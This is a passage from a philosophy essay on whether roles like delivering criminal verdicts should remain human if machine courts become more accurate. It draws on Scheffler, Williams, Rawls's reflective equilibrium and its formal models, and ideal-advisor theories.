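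Scheffler bases conservatism on people's attitudes. According to Nebel, Scheffler holds that valuing something partly consists in seeing oneself as having reasons to preserve it, and that people can value only things they are acquainted with. People now are acquainted with juries and can't be acquainted with courts that don't exist yet. This explains why they have a reason to favour juries, but people living under machine courts would be acquainted with those courts instead, and so would have a reason to favour them.

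Quigley relies on attachment more directly. He thinks that losing something one is attached to is painful, and that people who are always looking for improvements may be less happy than people content with what they have. He also thinks that attachment fades gradually after a loss, which would explain why people want to restore a college that changed last week but not one that changed five hundred years ago. In the example, nobody is attached to juries any more, so on his account the people there have no reason to miss them.

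Nebel proposes a reason for preserving things that doesn't depend on anybody's attachment to them, so it can outlast that attachment. He thinks that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, people have reason to preserve it when surviving would be good for it. On this view, the end of juries could have been bad for the jury system even if everyone later forgot about it. But it's hard to say what is good for a jury system apart from what is good for the people it serves. Nebel leaves open which things have a good of their own. He also allows that a conversation or a musical performance may have a proper end, after which nobody needs to prolong it, and perhaps a practice can have one too.

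### Whether trial by one's peers is one thing

All these accounts are easier to apply to a statue than to a practice. No one wants to preserve a single trial, which ought to end with a verdict, so what is valuable would have to be the practice of trial by one's peers. But that practice has changed so much that it may be a series of different practices under one name.

In England, juries became the usual way to try serious crimes after 1215, when the Church stopped priests from taking part in trials by ordeal. The first jurors were local men, and courts expected them to know something about the case already. A modern court would dismiss a juror who did. Parliament admitted women to juries in 1919 and allowed majority verdicts in 1967. If each version was a separate institution, people have already replaced the jury several times, and it is hard to see why the next replacement should be worse.

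It seems more natural to say that one practice survived these changes, because each generation of judges and jurors learned it from the last and altered only part of it. By that standard, a gradual move to machines could preserve the practice too. Jurors might first consult software, then review its verdicts, then review only contested ones, and finally stop meeting. The criminal court would have a continuous history, but trial by one's peers would have ended by the time jurors stopped meeting.

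So whether anything has ended depends on the description, and Cohen's principle doesn't determine which description to use. Nebel notes a similar difficulty with the status quo, since the same outcome can preserve one feature of the present and change another. Anyone who decides that peers matter more than the court's continuity has to explain what peers contribute. Most of the reason for favouring peers then comes from that explanation, such as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's claim that those who judge should also be open to judgement.

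Caring for the dying is even less like a statue, since it is a kind of activity rather than a particular thing, and people everywhere have done it, often without learning it from any single tradition. But people can be attached to kinds too. Nebel suggests that if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure and gained a greater one for intellectual pleasure, the loss would be regrettable even if they felt better overall. Similarly, someone with no attachment to any particular hospital or custom may hope that people will keep sitting with the dying.

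### What people born later could lose

The people in the example never had juries, so they haven't lost them in the way that Job lost his children, though they might still lack something. Aristotle's second book on poetry disappeared long before anyone now alive was born, and Nebel thinks we would have reason to recover it if we could. But we want it because it would probably be worth reading. Similarly, if the people of the machine courts have reason to bring back juries, the reason is that juries would be good for them or for defendants, and the fact that juries once existed adds little.

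Present people may have more at stake. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live full lives but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone alive has a normal lifespan but no more children are born. Scheffler expects that many people would lose interest in much of what they now do, including cancer research and perhaps art and scholarship. He concludes that people's present values depend on their confidence that others will live after them. He also thinks that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last.

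This gives people who value juries a reason to care whether juries continue after they die. But Scheffler's cases leave no one who could value anything, while the machine courts end one practice. A judge who learned that juries would end in a century would have as much reason as before to run a fair trial tomorrow. Someone who had spent their life trying to improve juries might be more discouraged, but not if juries ended because people had found a better way to protect defendants.

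Replying in the same book, Seana Shiffrin asks whether we want to preserve the particular things we value or the practice of valuing itself. If it's the practice, later people need only care about things for good reasons, and they could do that without juries. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that people have several reasons to want humanity to survive and flourish, including love of humanity and concern for the things they value. The future in the example could satisfy most of these reasons.

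### Williams's human prejudice

A different defence appeals to our being human. In *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, Bernard Williams considers the objection that favouring human beings is "speciesism", a prejudice like racism or sexism. He agrees that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he thinks the universe has no point of view from which human activities could be judged unimportant. On his view, human beings can matter more to us without mattering more absolutely.

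Williams's opponents still want a reason for preferring human beings. He answers that "it's a human being" already works as a reason. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking about anyone's intelligence or self-awareness. Racists and sexists, by contrast, seldom relied on race or sex alone when they had to justify themselves. They claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral, and those claims were false.

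Peter Singer would base moral status on properties such as self-awareness and the capacity to suffer rather than on species membership. Williams replies that choosing those properties also expresses a human point of view, since they have no more cosmic importance than species membership does. He is especially critical of the idea that people should try to adopt the view of an impartial observer who feels all the world's suffering equally. He thinks anyone who really felt that suffering for a few seconds and acted on it would destroy the planet. But an observer who also felt every creature's happiness might want the planet to continue.

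Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they plan to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our customs. Some people would collaborate, while others would resist with a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea people already use whenever they give human beings special consideration.

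Williams also argues that if the collaborators accept only principles they share with the aliens, those principles may not protect anything peculiar to humans. The aliens might even conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us, and Williams doesn't see how the collaborators could be sure that their reluctance to agree was more than self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left then is "Which side are you on?" But the collaborators could have a better answer than he allows, because a principle against killing people who want to live doesn't depend on species, and fair-minded aliens could accept it too.

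Singer replied in *Speciesism and Moral Status* (2009) that people in wars and racial conflicts have often asked which side someone is on to make any doubt about their own side look like treason. The question doesn't show that their side is right. Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), compares belonging to the same species with belonging to the same race. Both are biological relations, and neither is much like the relation between a parent and a child, which plausibly justifies some favouritism.

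Williams is right that racism has usually relied on false claims about its victims. But a racist could drop those claims and appeal to loyalty alone, and this would not make racism acceptable. So the fact that partiality towards humans doesn't need such claims can't be enough to justify it. Williams partly accepts this, saying that people can argue about the merits of any group loyalty and should be wary of the lies and violence that often accompany it. His essay makes a good case that loyalty to humanity is a coherent ethical idea, but a weaker case that this loyalty should settle a dispute.

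Williams's aliens resemble the machine courts, but in our example no one resists the courts. If present people object out of loyalty to humanity, they are defending human beings who don't want the protection. Williams also designed his defence for a world in which no other creature can ask us for a justification. He says that if the aliens arrived, anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them would have badly underestimated the problem. If the machines could ask why they may not judge cases, "because you aren't human" would need more defence than it does now.

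### Caring about people and caring about their roles

"Defend humanity" can mean ensuring that human beings live well or that they stay in charge. Williams's aliens would probably make people safer and more peaceful, so those who resist them must care about independence or human ways of life as well as safety and comfort.

Williams compares the resisters with Basque separatists, which helps to distinguish the two concerns. Someone can want every Basque person to be healthy, rich and free, and not mind if their grandchildren speak only Spanish. Someone else may be willing to accept a poorer Basque Country to keep the language alive. Both are partial to the Basques, but wanting the people to prosper doesn't commit anyone to wanting the language to survive.

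Similarly, people could hold every important role and have miserable lives, as many did under medieval kings and judges, or live well while machines held most of the roles. Partiality towards human beings may even favour the machine courts, because defendants are human and so are the victims of criminals whom juries wrongly acquit. A person who cares only about human welfare should want the more accurate courts, unless people would lose something that matters more. Hanson's charge that fear of AI is mere group preference doesn't apply to this person, who is willing to hand the role to machines.

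An argument from welfare to reserving roles for people needs a further premise. One possible premise is that roles protect welfare, because people who give up all power over the courts may be unable to correct the machines later. This is a claim about risk, and strong enough safeguards would answer it. Another is that a role is part of welfare, for instance because people live better when they govern themselves or care for their own parents. Anyone who argues this has to show that people can't get the same good in another way.

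Or they might value human verdicts for their own sake, even if those verdicts leave no human being better off. Only this last view depends on Cohen's respect for existing practices or Williams's loyalty to the species. Its supporters have to say how many wrongful convictions they would accept to keep human judges.

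## Reflective equilibrium: revising judgements and principles together

Someone may believe both that people should give verdicts and that courts should convict as few innocent people as possible. They may find that these beliefs conflict when they ask how many wrongful convictions they would accept to keep human judges. Reflective equilibrium is a method for dealing with such conflicts by repeatedly revising judgements and principles to fit each other until they agree. The name also refers to the resulting agreement. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

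### Goodman on rules and inferences

The idea comes from logic. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture published in 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies the rules people reason by. He answered that rules and particular inferences justify each other. Suppose someone proposes the rule that if all A are B and some B are C, then some A are C. Since all dogs are animals and some animals are cats, the rule implies that some dogs are cats. Nobody will accept that, so we drop the rule. We can also reject an inference because it breaks a rule. A gambler who has seen five heads in a row may feel sure that tails will come next, but he should drop that inference if it breaks a rule about coin tosses that he isn't willing to give up.

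Goodman admitted that this looks circular but called the circle virtuous, because he thought agreement between rules and inferences was the only justification either needed. He compared the process to defining a word. We define "tree" to fit the things people already call trees, then use the definition to decide cases that usage has left open. Sometimes we let a definition overrule usage, as when we accept a definition of "fish" that excludes whales. People could likewise fit a moral principle to cases they agree about, then use it to decide a case nobody has faced, such as the machine courts.

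But gamblers make this mistake all the time. If practice needs so much correction, it is hard to see why agreement with practice should justify anything. Norman Daniels discusses this objection in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. He suggests reading Goodman generously, so that the beliefs to be reconciled include the standards of good inference that logicians have worked out. Those standards reflect which inferences people abandon when they notice a conflict with inferences they won't give up.

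### Rawls on considered judgements

John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and made it prominent in ethics. He started from considered judgements rather than from every moral opinion a person has. People make considered judgements when they are able to judge well, have the opportunity to do so, and want to get the answer right. Rawls would leave out judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. On the question of machine courts, this would exclude the opinions of a judge who fears for his job and of someone who has just watched a frightening film about robots.

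The judgement that people should give verdicts can pass most of these tests, since many people hold it calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. It may fail the test of ability, because judging well requires being reasonably well informed, and nobody knows much about life in a society with machine courts. So the judgement that people should give verdicts today meets the tests better than the judgement that they should still do so in three centuries.

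Some philosophers think Rawls excludes too many judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who sees some appeal in equality but has little confidence in it. If this person leaves out every judgement they are unsure of, they lose the ones most likely to improve their views. Someone who firmly believes in human juries may likewise have only a faint sense that a prisoner wrongly convicted by a jury would have been better off if a machine had decided the case. They have reason to include that thought and see what supports it.

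### Two ways to settle the clash

Suppose a reader starts from the judgement that people should give criminal verdicts and looks for a principle that explains it. They also think that a judge should not hear cases while drunk, that nobody should sit on a jury trying their own brother, and that it was wrong to keep women off juries. One principle seems to explain all of this:

*Whoever judges most accurately should judge.*

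Drink and family loyalty make people judge badly, but being a woman does not. The principle even seems to explain the reader's starting judgement, because until now nothing could judge a criminal case more accurately than a person. But in the machine courts the machines are more accurate, so the principle implies that they should give the verdicts, which contradicts the reader's starting judgement.

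The reader can keep the principle and give up the judgement. They might decide that they always wanted the best judges available and mistook this for wanting human ones. Rawls thought people were especially likely to revise a judgement when an explanation of this kind undermined their confidence in it.

Or the reader can keep the judgement and change the principle:

*Of those who could themselves stand trial in the same courts, whoever judges most accurately should judge.*

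This adds Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's requirement that those who judge can also be judged. It still excludes drunk judges and defendants' brothers and allows women to serve, but it now excludes the machines too.

Both principles should be tested on a case without machines, because the second solution may look like a trick to protect human judges. If a foreign intelligence service had secretly recorded so much that its officers could say who committed each crime more accurately than any jury, the first principle would imply that these officers should give the verdicts. Many readers would reject this, even if the officers were perfectly honest. Those readers have a reason to doubt the first principle that is unrelated to being used to human judges.

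The second principle has awkward implications too. The Allied judges at Nuremberg in 1945 could never have stood trial before their own tribunal, which had authority only over the defeated side. Some critics called the trials victors' justice. But a reader who thinks the trials were right to go ahead has to change the principle again, perhaps by exempting crimes that no ordinary court could try. Each exception makes the principle fit the reader's judgements better but explain less.

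### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Either solution could lead to a narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person's judgements match a set of principles. Daniels gives an example of how much even this kind of reflection can change people's judgements. Many people at first think that rationing medical treatment by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everybody ages but nobody changes race, so a policy that treats people differently at different ages can treat everyone the same over their whole lives. Some conclude, to their surprise, that rationing by age may sometimes be acceptable.

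But two people can reach different narrow equilibria, and the method so far gives them no way to decide which to accept. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979), Daniels traced this problem to the view that a moral theory consists only of judgements and the principles that account for them. He argued that this view makes it nearly impossible to justify a theory without giving the judgements a privileged status. A wide equilibrium adds background theories, such as theories of what a person is or what morality is for, which must also fit with the judgements and principles.

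For the courts, the most useful background theory would be an account of what trials are for. If their purpose is to find out who committed a crime so that the state can prevent further crimes, the first solution is more attractive. The legal philosopher Antony Duff argues instead, in *Trials and Punishments* (1986), that a trial calls a member of the community to answer a charge of wrongdoing. His view favours the second solution, because answering to one's fellow citizens is different from having a machine establish what one did.

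To prevent circular arguments, Daniels requires the background theory to have some support apart from the judgements it is supposed to back up. A reader who accepts Duff's theory only because it favours human juries has no new reason to favour them. But the theory also explains why courts will not try a defendant who is too ill to understand the proceedings, even when the evidence leaves no doubt. This would be strange if trials only established facts. A critic could reply that the rule prevents mistakes, since a defendant who can't instruct a lawyer is easier to convict wrongly. The reader then has to ask whether they would keep the rule even if it prevented no mistakes.

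Rawls's own theory supplies another argument. He asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would occupy in it. Someone who might turn out to be an innocent defendant has reason to choose the more accurate courts. But if this imaginary choice leads to principles that conflict with our considered judgements, Rawls allows us to change the conditions under which people make it. The philosopher R. M. Hare objected that this rigs the result. A wide equilibrium should also include theories about the reader's own mind, and evidence that people favour whatever arrangement they already have.

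Nobody can consider every principle and every argument for it. Rawls admitted this and compared his theory with a few familiar rivals. A reader thinking about the courts can only do something similar, so they may have to revise any equilibrium they reach when they meet new arguments.

### A formal model

Goodman and Rawls did not say how to decide when a principle should give way and when a judgement should. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model that a computer can run. It represents a topic as a list of sentences, together with their negations and the logical links between them. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences they accept, and their initial commitments are C₀. A theory, T, is a consistent set of principles taken from the same list. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

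Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

- A is account, or how well the theory accounts for the commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the person does not accept.
- S is systematicity. It is high when a few principles imply a lot.
- F is faithfulness to the initial commitments. It falls when the person drops or denies one of them, but adding new commitments costs nothing.

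The three weights, written α, are never negative and add up to 1. Starting from C₀, the computer chooses the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. The score never falls, and the process always ends. It can still miss the best combination, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments.

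Suppose a reader can keep the judgement about human verdicts only by accepting a more complicated theory. Dropping it would allow a simpler theory but take the reader further from their initial judgements.

| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the judgement | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
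| Drop the judgement | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

With the first set of weights, keeping the judgement gets a score of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.72, which is lower than the score for dropping it, so the reader should drop it. With the second set they should keep it, although nothing about the courts has changed. Given these scores, dropping the judgement always scores higher if the weight on faithfulness is below 0.25, and keeping it always scores higher if that weight is above about 0.57. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining weight is divided between the other two criteria.

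The weight on faithfulness therefore measures how strongly present intuitions constrain the result. If it is 1, a person never gives up an initial commitment. If it is 0, their initial commitments do not affect which combination scores best, though they may still affect which one the process reaches.

The invented faithfulness score of 0.7 is lower than the model's formula would usually give. The formula divides the number of initial commitments a person has dropped or denied by the number of questions in the topic, squares the result, and subtracts it from 1. If the topic has seven questions, giving up one commitment lowers faithfulness only to about 0.98, and the reader would have to give up about four to bring it near 0.7. So the table makes sense only if the reader cares much more about human verdicts than about most of their other commitments. The published model counts all commitments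 equally, but Beisbart and colleagues say that different weights would be easy to add.

They tested the model on a small topic of seven sentences, with weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. In one case the initial commitments contradicted each other, and the computer dropped the one that was hardest to combine with the rest. They then ran the process from 500 random sets of initial commitments. It reached the highest available score in 95 per cent of runs, and in 75 per cent of those runs the theory implied every commitment and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. These results make it hard to dismiss the method as a vague metaphor, but they are not evidence that it leads to true moral views, because the score does not depend on truth.

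In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) numerically investigate formal models based on this one to improve the method.

### How much faithfulness to require

The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. In the model, how conservative the method is depends on the weight given to faithfulness, and Beisbart and colleagues consider several ways of choosing it. The method might require particular weights, the right weights might vary with the topic, or people might be free to choose their own. In the last case, a defender of juries could choose a high weight and a reformer a low one, and both would be following the method correctly. The model would then help them locate their disagreement but not resolve it.

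There are two reasons to give faithfulness some weight. The first is that initial commitments determine the subject of the inquiry. Someone who starts by asking what defendants are owed, and ends with a theory of how to reduce crime cheaply, may no longer be answering their original question. But this is only a reason to keep enough of the initial judgements to stay on the subject. A reader could give up the view that people should deliver verdicts, keep their views about fair hearings and the presumption of innocence, and still have a theory of what defendants are owed.

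The other reason is that initial judgements have some credibility of their own. The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks people should start with a presumption in their favour, because people can make a set of beliefs cohere by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. Michael DePaul allows a more radical change. For example, someone convinced by Marx or Nietzsche might abandon much of what they first believed. Elgin also accepts that people may give up an initial judgement when they have a reason to. She and DePaul mainly disagree about whether an initial judgement carries any weight before anyone has examined it.

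### Whether initial judgements are credible

Leon Kass, who chaired the council that wrote *Beyond Therapy*, thinks that even a reaction nobody can fully explain may be credible. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), written after scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, he argues that people's revulsion at cloning human beings expresses a wisdom they can't fully put into words. He compares it with the horror most people feel at incest between a father and his daughter, or at eating human flesh. Few people could fully justify that horror, but hardly anyone thinks it suspect for that reason. If Kass is right, the strong repugnance that Friis and Riley found towards AI clergy and childcare workers deserves some weight even where people can't explain it.

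Kass concedes that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. In 1958 only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people. Many of the others probably felt a repugnance as strong as anything Kass describes, so we can't tell wisdom from prejudice by the strength of the feeling. His examples also give him less support than they seem to, because people can say a good deal about what is wrong with incest, starting with the power a father has over his daughter. Unease about the machine courts deserves more credit if the people who feel it can trace it to a reason, such as that nobody answers for a mistake.

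Peter Singer thinks we should distrust many moral reactions because of where they come from. He discusses the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would divert it onto another track where it will kill one person, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. In brain scans, Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in areas linked to emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer points out that people have been able to kill each other by pushing throughout human evolution, but by diverting a trolley for only a century or two. He thinks this explains why we react differently to the two cases, and that how long a way of killing has been available cannot matter morally.

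This is a debunking argument. A debunker identifies the cause of a judgement, argues that this cause would have produced the judgement whether or not it was true, and concludes that the judgement is no evidence for its own truth. The argument is harder to apply to machine courts, because our ancestors never met a machine judge and can't have evolved a response to one. They may have evolved a distrust of outsiders who claim authority over the group, and machines may now trigger that distrust. This is a guess, and a debunker would need evidence for it.

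Even a well-supported debunking argument relies on moral judgements. Singer's claim that it makes no moral difference how long people have been able to kill in a certain way is a moral judgement, not a biological finding. Evolution has probably also shaped people's sympathy for the innocent, and the case for the machine courts depends on that sympathy. So a debunker needs some considered judgements to decide which evolved reactions deserve trust. Supporters of reflective equilibrium can accept Singer's theory as a background theory. They can either exclude the judgements it undermines from the outset or include them and revise them later.

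Brandt objected more generally that confidence in a moral judgement is no reason to think it credible, so making judgements coherent may only produce a consistent fiction. Defenders reply that someone who has compared their views with rival principles and arguments is usually in a better position than someone who has not.

That reply is sound as long as the judgements already have at least a little credibility. Similarly, when ten witnesses tell the same story, their agreement makes it much more likely to be true if each is slightly reliable and they haven't copied one another, but adds nothing if they are all guessing. Carl Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), accordingly describes the method as a balance between coherentism, which looks for justification in how beliefs fit together, and a foundationalism that allows for mistakes. He also recommends considering other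 people's beliefs and seeking a balanced range of experiences that might change one's own. A defender of juries could follow this advice by sitting through some trials and talking to people whom juries had wrongly convicted.

### Repugnant views that fit together

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath ask how the method should apply to someone whose considered judgement is that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. This person may be calm, confident and well informed about the facts, and have nothing to gain. If they then find principles that fit the judgement, they have followed the method.

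In the formal model, someone whose initial commitments are exactly what follows from a single principle gets the maximum score for account, systematicity and faithfulness, whatever the weights and however horrible the principle. A man in 1900 who thought only white men should judge crimes, and who accepted everything that followed from that view, could have scored higher than a neighbour who felt torn about it.

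One response is to admit only judgements that a person is already justified in holding. But then we need something other than reflective equilibrium to identify those judgements, and most supporters of the method think we should settle such questions during reflection, with all the relevant theories available. Others respond by comparing the random killer to a scientist so committed to creationism that no experiment changes their mind. Such a scientist may seem to follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions, but few people would blame the procedure. T. M. Scanlon adds that even if someone has searched conscientiously for equilibrium, we need not call their principles justified.

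These replies are reasonable, but anyone who makes them concedes that equilibrium alone does not justify a view. In the argument about the courts, a reader who reconciles the judgement about human verdicts with everything else they believe has shown that it can belong to a coherent outlook, but the people who live under the machine courts could do the same for the opposite judgement.

### Different starting points

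In the model, even one person can reach two different results from the same starting commitments. In one case that Beisbart and colleagues describe, a person starts with five commitments. One principle implies three of them and contradicts a fourth, and a rival principle does equally well with a different three. The two results have the same score, and a random choice in the process decides which one the person reaches. Rawls had allowed that the judgements people start from, or the course their reflection takes, might affect where they finish.

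Groups have even more difficulty. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model, in which every member of a community is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how the members deliberated, they found it surprisingly hard to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria. People separated by three centuries can't even deliberate together, and those born under machine courts would start from commitments formed by living with machines. If faithfulness to initial commitments has much weight, each side will stay close to where it started.

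Scanlon suggests looking for the step at which two people's reasoning diverged. They may have started with different considered judgements, revised them differently, or considered different principles. At each step, either person can ask whether their own choice was better or whether they should now change their mind. If both seem to have chosen well throughout, he thinks we should accept that more than one view can be equally justified. He does not regard this as relativism, because the claim that two views are equally justified is as objective as the claim that one is better.

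This advice helps a reader who imagines arguing with someone from the machine courts. If that person never considered the case of the foreign intelligence service, the reader may have noticed something the person missed. If the person considered it and would happily accept the officers' verdicts, the disagreement is deeper, and the reader has to ask why they themselves would not.

In his later work, Rawls looked for principles that people could accept from very different starting points, each for their own reasons. For example, supporters and opponents of machine courts might agree that no conviction should stand without a chance to challenge it. Supporters would value the rule because it catches errors, and opponents because it lets the defendant answer the charge.

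Some philosophers also involve the public in this process. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people, and people who provide services to them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. Defendants, victims and former jurors could improve a theory of verdicts in the same way. But the people in the example cannot take part in this, just as they cannot help revise Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

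### From familiar cases to remote ones

People who judge ordinary situations well may judge strange ones badly. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Edouard Machery argues that philosophers' thought experiments tend to be unreliable because they often describe unusual situations and separate features that normally go together. He also reviews experiments in which people's answers varied with their background or the way a case was presented, and concludes that we should suspend judgement about many such cases.

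Training does not seem to solve the problem. In a 2015 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral scenarios affected professional philosophers' judgements too, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A reader can at least check for order effects by starting one day with the innocent people whom the machines acquit, and another day with a defendant alone in a room with a machine. If their judgement of the courts depends on which they imagined first, it deserves little trust.

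The machine courts fit Machery's description well. In ordinary life, verdicts come from people who live under the same law, can feel pity, and can explain their decisions to a neighbour. The example removes all of these features at once and adds an accuracy no court has ever had. A reader may feel uneasy because any of these features is missing, or because strange courts are usually associated with injustice.

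Goodman's comparison with definitions suggests that readers can fit a principle to familiar cases, where their judgement is better, and then apply it to the future, without having to trust a direct reaction to the remote case. The cases they use can differ from ordinary trials in one respect at a time. For example, many places already use cameras to detect speeding, so people can ask what they would object to if nobody reviewed the resulting fines.

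But familiar cases may not be enough to choose the principle, as Goodman himself showed for predictions. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the first implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

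The same problem affects the two principles about judges. Until machines could judge crimes, the most accurate judges were nearly always people who could stand trial themselves, so almost every actual case fits both principles. They conflict mainly in unusual cases like Nuremberg or the intelligence service, and Machery would warn us about our reaction to the intelligence service case. Goodman preferred "green" to "grue" because people have used "green" successfully in many past predictions and nobody has used "grue". A similar test for ethics would favour principles with a long record of settling disputes well. The principle that courts should try to avoid convicting the innocent has such a record, but the principle that only those who can be judged may judge has hardly ever been tested against an alternative that was better at avoiding mistakes.

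Readers can still judge parts of the example, because some considerations are just as familiar when applied to the distant future. Years in prison will be bad for an innocent person in three centuries for much the same reasons as now. Familiar judgements give least guidance on whether that person also loses something when no human being hears their case, so readers have reason to be less confident about that.

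### A starting point that can move

Singer and Joseph Raz object that reflective equilibrium is almost empty, because whenever critics find a fault in people's judgements, supporters add the criticism to the background theories and continue using the method. Scanlon largely accepts this description but denies that the method is empty. It rules out deciding in advance that one class of judgements is justified on some other basis and so need not compete with the rest, or that a whole class of considered judgements should be left out.

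These two prohibitions determine how the method can use a role intuition as an anchor. The first means the intuition can't be a final standard. In the model, someone who treats all their present judgements as final puts all the weight on faithfulness and has nothing to gain from further reflection. The second counts against the sceptic, who wants to exclude role intuitions from judgements about the distant future. Sceptics can still argue that expected change makes an intuition less credible, but they have to do so during the process, where others can answer them.

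The method therefore supports using a role intuition as a revisable starting point. It gives less support for treating the intuition as evidence, because reflection alone can't show how reliable such intuitions are. A long history of similar judgements that people still held after learning new information would be better support.

A reader who starts from the judgement that people should give verdicts should be able to say what would change their mind. For instance, they might accept the foreign intelligence officers' verdicts if defendants had a good right of appeal. In that case, they do not require a judge to be someone who could stand trial, and they should be willing to accept verdicts from the machines on the same terms.

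## Leaving the question to later reflection

A reader can spend years reconciling their judgements with their principles and still not know whether the machine courts would be worse than human ones. They could then defer to what they, or their successors, would conclude after better reflection. On this proposal, an intuition about which roles belong to people should guide judgement only if it would survive that reflection.

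### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers have developed the idea mainly for a single person's good. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, complete knowledge of the world and of A's own psychology, unlimited imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve goals. He calls the result A+. He then asks A+ "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" in A's actual circumstances, as quoted in the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007).

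Railton asks what A+, the fully informed version of A, would want for A rather than for himself, because the two have different needs. A 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by a user called crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and so has reason to look up when it starts. A fully informed person would already know. Similarly, fully informed people would know who had committed every crime and would have no use for trials. The useful question is whether they would want us, who don't know, to have human judges.

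Rosati (1995) calls views of this type "Ideal Advisor" accounts. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that they are appealing partly because they make a person's good depend on something in that person. If a person's good had no connection with anything they could care about, it would be hard to see why they should take an interest in it.

Michael Smith extends the idea to reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He thinks people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual situation. He also thinks that when we talk about such reasons, we assume all fully rational people would want the same thing for anyone in that situation. If he is right, people today and people living under the machine courts would agree once they had reflected enough. If fully rational people would still disagree, Smith's theory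 implies that there are no such reasons.

### Whether one advisor could compare the lives

An ideal advisor on the courts might need to know both what it is like to serve on a jury and what it is like to grow up where nobody has judged a crime for centuries. In 1994 David Sobel argued that people can assess some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. A former juror, for example, can't find out what it is like never to have thought of judging anyone.

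According to crazy88, Sobel thought the most plausible solution was an advisor who lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But this advisor would look back on each life as someone shaped by all the others, and might misjudge what it had been like to live it. The process might also drive the advisor mad. An advisor who stayed sane might see the actual person's life much as we would see our own life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. Sobel also pointed out that an advisor's outlook would change over time, so the person would have many advisors who disagreed, and picking the one from a particular day would be arbitrary.

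Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further worry that the limitations these theories remove help shape our capacity to value things. An advisor who could see directly whether each defendant was guilty would never have had to trust a judge, and might not understand why people care who judges them.

Rosati has two objections of her own, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One is that a person may not care what their advisor wants. A tactless person's advisor needs empathy to understand how that person hurts their friends, but the advisor's wishes may not move someone who has no empathy. The other is that an advisor who could fully appreciate both a sensitive life and an insensitive one would have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, and suggests that "full information" could mean everything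 the person is capable of knowing. This makes the advisor more familiar but less useful here, because present people may be incapable of knowing what it is like to grow up under machine courts.

These objections are strongest against the claim that an advisor's approval is what makes something good, since such a theory needs a clear answer in every case. As crazy88 and their co-author point out, an imperfect method for finding out what people value can still be useful. Patients who had spent one month with human nurses and the next with machines could tell us a lot about the hospices in the example, although none of them would have lived in a world without human nurses.

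### Why an anti-realist should idealise

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks why anti-realists should prefer improved judgements to actual ones. He compares judgement to a watch. People who want to know the time have reason to keep their watch in good order, because a working watch is more reliable. But if the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and nobody would have a reason to repair it. Similarly, realists can prefer improved judgements because they are more likely to match moral truths. But if people's desires make things valuable, as some anti-realists think, there seems to be nothing for improved desires to get right.

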